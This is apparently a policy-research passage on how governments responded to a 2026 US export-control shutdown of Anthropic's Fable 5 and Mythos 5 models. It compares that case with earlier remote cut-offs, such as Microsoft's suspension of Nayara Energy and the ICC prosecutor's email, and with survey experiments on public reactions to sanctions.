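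Very few governments could check for themselves, but Britain could because its AI Security Institute had tested both models before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a US agency that would review an urgent claim within 72 hours, order a temporary remedy if necessary and publish a written finding within 30 days. This process would at least give a host government something to examine while its services were down.

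### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

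Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also applied to a hospital in London. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

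The larger dispute is over what counts as an export. American rules cover sending a controlled item abroad and also *deemed exports*, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

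Commerce could reply that a model's answers can give away the model, because a foreign laboratory could ask an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the replies, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility is not enough to make sharing object code a controlled release, the essay argues, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

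Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a legal argument that avoids this problem. An individual answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something already under export control, such as hacking tools. He considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face. But the published letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

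Members of Congress from both parties raised similar doubts. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four of them asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice required by the law on emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that letters imposing controls do not necessarily need the interdepartmental review that a licence application gets. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

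These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. A host state therefore could not count on American law to keep a service running during an emergency, even if the order later turned out to be illegal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

### The Remote Access Security Act

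Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give such orders a clearer legal basis. It would extend export controls to foreigners who reach a controlled item through a network, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, argued in Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that existing export law does not explicitly address remote access.

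Rozenshtein treats the bill as evidence that remote use is not clearly an export today, since otherwise the House would not have needed to pass it. That inference is fair but not decisive, because legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power the government may already have.

The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, which had taken no further recorded action by June, and there is no sign it has become law since. It could still pass as part of the annual defence bill, but it is unclear whether it is one of the two bills Senator Scott agreed to attach along with the Chip Security Act.

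The bill could matter more to host states than the June order did. American-designed chips can remain under US export rules after they leave the United States. If those rules also covered access to the chips over a network, Commerce might be able to order an American cloud company to close a foreign ministry's account even when the chips were in the ministry's own country.

### What governments said

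On the Sunday after the order, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and called them a shared challenge. He added that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission objected to how the US government had treated Europeans but did not dispute that government's right to act.

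Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was even more careful about blame. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes him: "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation." He thought Canada would be wrong only if it failed to learn from the shutdown and diversify. At the G7 summit that week he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider.

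The British government was cautious too. On 16 June one minister told the House of Lords that it was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation, but declined to discuss American export decisions, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the matter as a question of Britain's own AI capability.

Most of the angry statements came from politicians who did not have to negotiate with Washington. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, calling the shutdown a wake-up call. A Dutch member of the European Parliament spoke of "digital colonization". *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models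 Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for European control of AI. President Emmanuel Macron, who had to deal with Trump, instead promoted a joint effort with India to build trustworthy AI.

A government that wanted to complain could have cited US policy. A week before the order, the president had issued a memorandum instructing US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their people depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the US government then made Anthropic do this to US allies. Citing the memorandum would be even more useful to a host state whose own ministry had lost its computing.

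Singapore gave the fullest considered answer, although it came on 7 July, after the models were back. An opposition member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, had asked whether the country needed continued access to the most advanced models, how the government would secure it against further American restrictions, and how far behind Singapore could afford to fall. The digital ministry's written reply, published by MDDI (2026), made these points:

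- The most advanced models help with particular tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but these are a small share of demand. Capable models are already available for most other uses.
- Export controls and geopolitics will keep affecting access for the foreseeable future, so Singapore should be realistic and make the most of what it can get.
- The government will maintain access to a range of models through several providers, and will keep arguing internationally for an open AI ecosystem.

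The reply did not criticise the United States, ask for a guarantee, or say how far behind would be too far. It describes *hedging*, which means keeping or building alternatives to a supplier without breaking with it. Singapore is a better guide than the EU to how the UAE or Malaysia might react, because it is a small trading state that relies on foreign AI companies and has reasons to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

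The UAE and Malaysia do not appear to have commented officially on the order. No official statement from Saudi Arabia or India has come to light either, although the evidence on these two is thinner. People in these countries did notice the shutdown. tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi had lost Fable 5 but could still use Anthropic's older models. A Malaysian commentary reposted on MEXC argued that the country would not build such a model this decade and should stop assuming that foreign ones would always be available. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) described a renewed debate in India about dependence on foreign AI.

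The UAE's silence is hard to interpret. The country was about to benefit when the US loosened its chip export rules in July, so it had a strong reason not to criticise Washington in June. It may also have felt that it had lost too little to justify a statement. Its silence would have been more informative if an order had stopped a government service in Abu Dhabi.

### Requests for exemption

Britain spent the first weekend asking the White House to restore its access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials thought any relaxation would probably apply to every country. The evidence for the refusal comes from unnamed sources, but Britain is not known to have received an exemption,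 and the controls ended for everyone at once.

The EU held its own talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as one of the bodies that the order cut off. This seems to overstate ENISA's access. According to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation to the agency had not yet led to actual access, so the order interrupted only a negotiation.

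Before the controls ended, only Anthropic's foreign staff and the organisations on Lutnick's list of 26 June received exemptions. Anthropic describes the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model again, but the French government still could not.

This result is discouraging for a host that expects its friendship with Washington to protect it in the first days of an emergency, because Britain is among the closest American allies, had tested the models itself and asked for an exemption within days. But it does not show that every such request would fail. Britain wanted access to a model that Washington considered dangerous anywhere. It would be much easier for the United States to agree to leave a hospital's servers running while it dealt with a dangerous model elsewhere in the same data center.

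### What had changed by December

| Government | First week | Known steps by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Warned against discrimination | Held talks with Washington; its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September |
| United Kingdom | Asked for an exemption | Pointed to existing spending on national AI |
| Canada | Called for diversification | None clearly tied to the order |
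| France | Promoted joint work with India | Announced that a domestic supplier would replace Palantir |
| Singapore | No known statement | Promised to use several providers |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India | No known official statement | None clearly tied to the order |

France took the clearest step when it announced that it would replace Palantir, an American data analysis company, with a domestic supplier, and cited the Anthropic case. French officials were already moving away from other American products, so the order may have given them a public reason to do what they already wanted to do.

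Much of the spending politicians mentioned in June predated the order. The British minister cited £1.6 billion for national AI capabilities, made up of a £500 million fund for British firms and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, and described both as existing commitments. The European Commission had published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The package aims to triple EU data center capacity within five to seven years and would need an estimated €422 billion of investment, but the Commission had not decided how to pay for it. Nolan notes that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

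Meanwhile, Europeans kept trying to get more American AI. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The same article relays a report that Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, so even a government with respected testers could not count on early access.

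Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access before the next crisis and prepare to run models on their own machines. They think only a handful of countries can train the most advanced models. There is no sign that any government won a guarantee from Washington after June.

No government is known to have retaliated for the order, whether by imposing a tariff, fining Anthropic or restricting an American company. France's replacement of Palantir comes closest, but choosing another supplier is an ordinary commercial decision, and France presented it as a way to reduce its dependence.

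### Why the responses stayed mild

Most users had lost very little. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few essential services could have depended on it. The Labour politician Al Carns said that British hospitals were piloting it, which is more plausible than some reports that they had built it into their work. Older Anthropic models and its competitors' models kept running. Another company's model would not replace a cloud region that a ministry had used for years if the operator suspended it.

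Americans had also lost access, which one member of the House of Lords used to argue that Washington had no hidden agenda. The shared loss also gave foreigners powerful allies. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Washington to drop the controls. If Washington shut down only a data center in the UAE, American companies that used the site might object, but customers in the United States would mostly keep their service and have little reason to lobby.

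The shutdown was also short, and governments could see early on that it might be. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and officials spoke of it lasting weeks. A government that expected its access back soon had little to gain from a public fight that might delay its return. Eighteen days is too little time to pass a law or build a data center, so the lack of retaliation is weak evidence of how governments would react to a shutdown lasting months.

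Governments outside the United States also had little to bargain with, because there were no idle machines on their territory to seize or inspect. A host state with a disabled data center might still choose to negotiate quietly, but it could put pressure on the supplier in ways that the UK and the EU could not in June.

Sitting governments mostly did not demand proof of the danger or accuse Washington of using its allies in a domestic quarrel, though the weak evidence gave them grounds to do both. A host state might therefore complain even less about a brief shutdown in response to an attack that everyone could see.

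## Earlier remote cut-offs of foreign technology and what the affected states did

The June 2026 order took away models that the public had used for three days. In 2024 and 2025, suppliers had cut foreign users off from technology those users relied on much more, including battlefield intelligence, a refinery's business software and home solar equipment. In the six cases below, those who lost the service usually tried to restore or replace it. No government is known to have retaliated against the supplier, though some of those affected later moved to other suppliers.

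| Case | Who decided, and stated reason | Who owned the equipment | Notice | What stopped, and for how long | First official response | Affected side over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made solar inverters, November 2024 | Apparently the maker; units not approved for that market | Households and businesses | None known | Unknown number of inverters; duration unknown | None in public from the US government | Commercial dispute between maker and US distributor |
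| US intelligence and imagery for Ukraine, March 2025 | US government; doubts about Ukraine's commitment to peace talks | US government and a US satellite company | Little or none | Intelligence sharing and an imagery service; about a week | Conciliatory | Accepted a US ceasefire proposal; took more French intelligence |
| International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, by May 2025 | Disputed; US sanctions | Microsoft ran the service; the court managed its users | Talks from February | One official's account; no known restoration | Dutch government criticised the sanctions but accepted US authority over US firms | Court replaced Microsoft's office software |
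| Nayara Energy and Microsoft, July 2025 | Microsoft; EU sanctions | Microsoft ran the cloud; Nayara held paid licences | None, by Nayara's account | Email, meetings and data access; two to eight days | None known from the Indian government; Nayara sued | Stayed with Microsoft at first; India considered local cloud rules |
| Nayara Energy and SAP, July 2025 | SAP; EU sanctions | Nayara had the software installed | Unclear | Support and software keys; unresolved in March 2026 | None known from the Indian government | Lawsuit continued |
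| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft; its ban on mass surveillance | Microsoft, partly in the Netherlands | Public review began six weeks earlier | Some storage and AI services; no known restoration | No comment on the record | Moved its data elsewhere |

### Nayara Energy and its two software suppliers

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft is a major shareholder, and the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025.

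Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and meeting software. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that it could no longer reach "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" despite having paid for the licences in full. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that the company also moved its communications to the Indian provider Rediff.

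Microsoft restored the services on the morning of Wednesday 30 July, before the court hearing. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, but *The Nayara Problem* (readprecedent) dates it to 22 July. The earlier date is plausible because the court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and lawyers would have needed time to prepare the case.

Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in the company's favour, but Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that the company withdrew it. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. It apparently did not have to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service.

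Nayara's refinery kept running after the company lost email. Nayara did cut back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

SAP, a German company whose software handles accounting and other business operations, had also suspended services. Nayara asked the court to restore the position as it stood before 24 July. According to Delhi High Court (2025), Nayara wanted back expert support, keys for installing the software on new hardware, and keys for customising or moving the software it already had. Without these, as without updates, installed software may keep working until something around it changes.

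Outlook Business' *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services* reports that SAP's suspension of software services prevented Nayara from issuing invoices under India's revised goods and services tax. Nayara said its contract was with SAP's Indian subsidiary, so European sanctions were irrelevant. SAP answered that the subsidiary's German parent controlled the services and might break EU law by restoring them.

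In September 2025 the Delhi High Court declined to order SAP to restore Nayara's service immediately, because the judge wanted SAP's written reply first, Jha reports in *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. The case was still open in March 2026, when the court was due to hear it again, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*. Nayara could bring its complaint to an Indian court, but this did not quickly restore a service that a company in Germany controlled.

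The Indian government mostly stayed out of both disputes. Its foreign ministry had objected to the EU's sanctions when they were announced, saying India did not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, but it is not known to have publicly criticised either software company. A host government could similarly leave the first response to a local firm and a judge, and keep the dispute out of its relations with the supplier state.

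Some of India's later moves are weak evidence of a reaction to the Nayara dispute. By December 2025, the government had moved about 1.27 million official email accounts to a platform from the Indian company Zoho, according to *MeitY mandates NIC email system* (Bose, 2025). But Zoho's founder said the government had chosen the company through a 2023 tender, Scroll.in reports, so the dispute cannot explain that choice. StartupTalky's *Indian Government Considers Sovereign Cloud Mandate for Critical Sectors* describes a possible rule requiring energy, telecoms and banking companies to use Indian cloud systems, and links its urgency to Nayara. Such a rule would be a much stronger reaction, but the report gives little detail and there is no sign that India adopted it.

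### The Netherlands and the International Criminal Court

The Netherlands hosts the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other serious international crimes. The Dutch government therefore had to respond when the court lost a service because of another state's decision, much as a host state would after a remote shutdown.

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press, relying on court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (quoted on the mailing list Nexa, 2025).

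Who closed the account is still disputed. Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, without saying who disconnected him. It also said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

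In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court had decided to end the service. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that one MP replied that the prosecutor would hardly have stopped using his own account. Microsoft later asked the committee to correct Milward's evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

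The uncertainty made it easy for governments to say little. The British government declined to comment because it understood that Microsoft had strongly denied the reports (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025). The Dutch cabinet would neither confirm nor deny them.

Dutch MPs were quicker to see a wider danger. DutchNews.nl's *MPs urge ministers to take action and end US cloud reliance* (2025) describes how alarm grew within days over the government's own use of American email and data storage. The cabinet was much calmer in its answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025). On 1 July it said it disapproved of the sanctions but recognised American jurisdiction over American companies. The foreign minister had raised the matter with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the ministry had asked the acting head of the US embassy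 to explain the sanctions.

The cabinet also spoke to Dutch businesses to discourage *overcompliance*, or going further than sanctions require. It called the American measures specific to one situation and promised to examine a government-run cloud for some services. It said that reducing dependence on foreign suppliers would take years. When asked, it said the sanctions did not endanger the independence of vital infrastructure, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025).

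The International Criminal Court (ICC) acted faster than the Netherlands, its host state. Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reports that the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, paid staff months in advance, and arranged emergency banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

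The court was still exposed to American sanctions after it changed to European suppliers. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared those sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews (*Америка бьет по Европе*, 2026). After a remote shutdown, a host state's local replacement supplier could likewise still need American banks or customers.

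In October 2026, Rubio announced sanctions on the entire International Criminal Court (ICC) that would cut it off from American technology and finance providers from April 2027. *Jetten condemns planned US sanctions against ICC, urges dialogue* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, condemned the decision and promised to defend the court "brick by brick". Jetten still wanted talks with Washington in the six months before the sanctions were due to start. He would not say whether the Netherlands would ask the EU to use its blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions.

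That caution has a practical reason. Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), an interview with sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton, argues that most companies would rather pay an EU fine than lose access to the American financial system. Sexton instead recommends stronger public criticism, guarantees for companies that keep serving the court, and help for the court in finding other suppliers. He cites a court official's estimate that over 90 percent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

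The Dutch government took a harsher tone as the threat spread from one prosecutor to the whole court, but it still preferred negotiation to retaliation. Part of the reason may be that Dutch ministries kept their own American software throughout.

### The Israeli unit that had time to leave

Microsoft decided on its own to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain subscriptions, including storage and AI services.

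Microsoft had examined its own business records without looking at the customer's files. It ended only specified services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A cut-off this narrow would give a host government less to complain about, if the company could identify the right accounts.

The unit, Unit 8200, had already prepared. It appears to have moved the data it had stored in the Netherlands out of the country within days of The Guardian's first report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the newspaper's sources as saying that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Israeli military did not comment on the record. Lawfare reports that unnamed officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up its data and suffered no damage.

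Those officials had reason to play down any harm, and a public protest would have drawn more attention to the surveillance. A host that had done nothing wrong before an AI emergency would have less reason to keep quiet. It might also have only hours to prepare, whereas the Israeli unit had weeks.

### Ukraine and the solar owners

Ukraine suffered a much more urgent loss when the United States paused military aid and then intelligence sharing after the televised quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky on 28 February 2025. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March and said that Trump had doubted Zelensky's commitment to peace. Two days later, the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that distributes commercial satellite images.

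Zelensky had begun to make amends before Ratcliffe spoke. On 4 March, after the pause in military aid, he called the quarrel regrettable and said he was ready to work under Trump's leadership towards peace. In a joint statement at talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire and the United States lifted the pause. Russian forces had meanwhile retaken much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their offensive there had started before the pause, so it is difficult to say how much the missing intelligence mattered.

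Ukraine had made public concessions to the United States, but it also welcomed another intelligence supplier and reduced its dependence. In January 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check this figure, and Ukraine continued to use American intelligence too.

The solar inverter case is the closest to an off-switch in a chip, because it affected machines that local people owned. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. Reuters reported in May 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024. Reuters could not establish how many were disabled or how much this affected electricity supplies.

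The incident led to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and its American distributor, Sol-Ark. According to the solar trade press, owners saw a message saying their unit was not allowed in their country, which Deye attributed to an automatic authorisation check. If so, the check worked much like the region locking proposed for AI chips. Most of the people who lost the use of their equipment had no part in the dispute over sales rights.

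The US Department of Energy declined to comment on the incident, although Reuters reported concern among officials. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered the shutdown, which made it easier to leave the matter to the companies. Other governments were already worried about this kind of access, and Lithuania's parliament voted on 12 November 2024, apparently before most owners noticed a problem, to block Chinese remote control of larger solar and wind plants. A state can thus restrict a foreign supplier as a precaution.

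### How essential the service was

Losing more essential services did not always produce an angrier response. Ukraine lost the most essential services but made concessions within days, while an oil company that had lost its email accused Microsoft of corporate overreach and went to court. Israel kept quiet about losing cloud services, but the unit affected says it had copies of the data.

The cases better fit the idea that states respond more urgently when the service is essential. Ukraine needed the intelligence while its soldiers were fighting, whereas the Dutch cabinet could discuss a years-long transition because its own computers still worked. If a shutdown in Malaysia stopped hospital systems, officials might likewise put restoring them ahead of a public dispute, though they could become angrier once patients were safe.

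Ukraine is an extreme case even for this purpose. It was at war, depended on the United States for both weapons and intelligence, and could not have replaced either in a week. A government that lost its cloud services would be under great pressure, but it would usually have more time and more alternative suppliers.

### Whether the supplier was an ally

Ukraine, Israel and the Netherlands rely on the United States for military support, and none of them retaliated against it or Microsoft. This is consistent with friendly states reacting mildly to their suppliers. But India is not a formal ally of the EU or the United States, and its government was at least as restrained towards SAP and Microsoft. The American government also said almost nothing publicly about the inverters, although China is its main rival.

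Alliances also did little to prevent changes of supplier. Ukraine took more intelligence from France, and the ICC changed to German software with its Dutch host's broad support. Friendship with Washington may affect what the UAE or Saudi Arabia would say after a shutdown more than what they would buy. The six cases include no shutdown of government services by a rival state, so they cannot show how much harsher the response to one would be.

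### Whether a quick remedy existed

Nayara is the best comparison because the company, the sanctions and the court were the same in both disputes. Microsoft restored service within days, and Nayara dropped its petition. SAP did not, and Nayara was still pursuing its case against SAP more than seven months later. Israel's quiet response also fits, since Unit 8200 could store its data elsewhere.

The Microsoft and SAP disputes differed in more than how long the service was off, which weakens the comparison. Microsoft restored the service two days after the court issued its notice, so Nayara's lawsuit may have prompted it to act quickly. SAP, a German company, faced a more direct legal risk from EU sanctions than Microsoft did.

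Khan's move to Proton Mail counts against this explanation. He had a working replacement almost immediately, yet the court spent the next year removing Microsoft's office software because it expected more sanctions, which a new email address for one official did nothing to prevent. A quick remedy can end a dispute without removing the fear of another cut-off.

Ukraine could also restore its service quickly, but only by satisfying the United States. If giving in counts as a remedy, the explanation can fit almost any mild response. It is more useful to count only steps the affected side can take without concessions, such as using a backup or another supplier. Ukraine had no adequate remedy of that kind, yet its response was mild.

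Of the three explanations, whether a quick remedy existed best accounts for how long these disputes lasted. It does less to explain who changed supplier, which seems to depend more on the continuing threat of another cut-off than on the length of the first one.

### Promises that suppliers made afterwards

Customers angered by a cut-off sometimes obtained better terms. Outlook Business' *Microsoft revamps governance model for India's public sector after Nayara dispute* reports that Microsoft offered public bodies and critical infrastructure companies in India clearer notice, a way to escalate disputes, and remedies if a foreign government forced a suspension. Microsoft also promised to use legal channels.

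Milward made similar commitments to the British committee. He said Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts and sold a version of its cloud that could do some kinds of work while disconnected for a time. One MP objected that Microsoft would ultimately obey the US government. Anthropic's compliance within hours in June 2026 lends that objection some support. The disconnected version could keep the hospital services it covers running on the first day of a cut-off, and a host state would be wise to test it beforehand.

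### Why six cases say little about the odds

The known cases probably include too many disputes and too few quiet settlements to represent all cut-offs. Outsiders learned about the prosecutor's email from court staff, and about the inverters mostly from owners and journalists. A bank that lost its cloud account for a day and got it back after a phone call would have good reasons to tell nobody. The known cases may also miss customers who changed supplier without saying anything publicly.

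Suppliers also choose whom to cut off. The targets in these cases included a company under sanctions, one prosecutor, a military unit already facing criticism and a country that depended heavily on American help. A company might hesitate to cut off a government that could seize billions of dollars' worth of its chips. If suppliers avoid the customers most likely to retaliate, the public record will contain few cases of retaliation, however strongly those customers would have reacted.

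None of these shutdowns was meant to contain an emergency. If an attack were visible, a government might be more willing to accept a sudden loss. But an emergency shutdown might also come without notice, rest on weak evidence and do much broader damage than Microsoft did by closing selected subscriptions. The cases don't show which effect would be stronger.

The cut-offs affected a state body only in Ukraine and Israel, both of which were at war with American support. The Indian and Dutch governments could treat the loss as at least partly someone else's problem. None of these cases involved a government at peace losing the computing that its own ministries and hospitals used every day, which a shutdown under Arrangement B could cause.

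Six cases would be too few to establish that retaliation is unlikely, even if the sample were perfect. If governments retaliated after 39 percent of cut-offs, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no retaliation in six independent cases. These six were not independent, since three involved Microsoft and two involved Nayara. They are evidence, however, that a government can respond mildly to a serious loss.

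## Survey experiments and crisis exercises

In a real cut-off, the supplier's motive, the importance of the service and the length of the outage occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a government reacted to. Survey experiments can separate these causes, and crisis exercises let researchers watch officials reason about an emergency. No published study of either kind appears to put people in the position of a host state whose AI computing someone abroad has switched off. The most similar experiments suggest that people resent a country that puts pressure on theirs, though the reason for the pressure can matter more than the pressure itself. In the closest AI exercises, the players governed the state with authority over the AI, and none is known to have played a host state.

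### Pressure from another country

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, then ask them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers, apart from sampling error, comes from the difference in the story.

Even a mild economic measure can cause a backlash. In 2015 the European Union decided that goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank should carry origin labels. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit found in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* that the decision increased Israelis' hostility towards Europe and their support for hardline policies. They also ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents tended to support concessions only in the extreme case of a comprehensive boycott by a key strategic ally. Ukraine was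 in a similar position when it lost American intelligence in 2025, and the UAE might be if Washington closed every American cloud region there at once.

Experiments in China are more relevant because they covered technology and China, like the Gulf monarchies, is not a democracy. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found that US trade barriers made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments found the same for technology cooperation. An experiment in Argentina had a similar result. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States, which the researchers call direct reciprocity. But people also became less supportive of trade with countries that had done nothing to China. If a host's public reacted like this to an American shutdown, European suppliers might suffer too, and a domestic company could benefit most.

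People can react more strongly to the reason for a measure than to the measure itself. *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, by the political scientist Timothy Frye, draws on two surveys in Russia. Information about Western sanctions did not make Russians rally around their government, and some groups withdrew support from it. Support for the countries imposing the sanctions also fell. Respondents reacted more strongly when reminded that the sanctions were a response to Russia's annexation of Crimea. Most Russians approved of the annexation, so the reminder brought to mind something they were proud of. An AI emergency would give a host state's citizens no similar source of pride to defend, so a good reason for the shutdown might calm them. However, there is little evidence on which to base a forecast. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), who study Iran, point out that few researchers have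 tested how sanctions affect public opinion in the targeted countries.

### Who benefits and who gets hurt

*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) tested how Americans judge interference by a foreign state. In March and April 2018, the study had 2,948 adults read about a hypothetical 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan stayed out, endorsed a candidate, made a threat or ran an operation to influence the result. When the country stayed out, 5 percent disapproved of its behaviour. An endorsement raised disapproval by 35 percentage points, and stronger interference raised it further.

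Reactions to the same act also depended heavily on whom it helped. Among Democrats, trust in the election and in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when an endorsement or threat favoured the Republican, but hardly changed when it favoured the Democrat, according to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute. Republicans showed a similar bias. Citizens of a host state might likewise accept a shutdown that protected their own hospitals and resent an identical one that protected only American networks. In either case they might not support military force, since Tomz and Weeks found that Americans rejected military responses to election interference.

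Deaths from a shutdown could make the host's public more willing to retaliate. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, varied the effects of a cyber attack on the United States and how sure officials were of the culprit. Americans were much more willing to support airstrikes if the attack had killed people than if it had caused economic damage. When both political parties agreed on who was responsible, support rose for a wider range of responses, though by less. If Washington announced the shutdown itself, a death in a hospital that lost its computing could be unusually easy to attribute.

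Most people still start with restraint. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports a survey experiment in which 800 Americans responded to a cyber crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred to go on the offensive. In related games, players acting as China's leadership tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. These scenarios involved an adversary, and a shutdown by a friendly supplier that could cite an emergency would presumably provoke a milder reaction.

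### Feelings about foreign data centers and foreign AI

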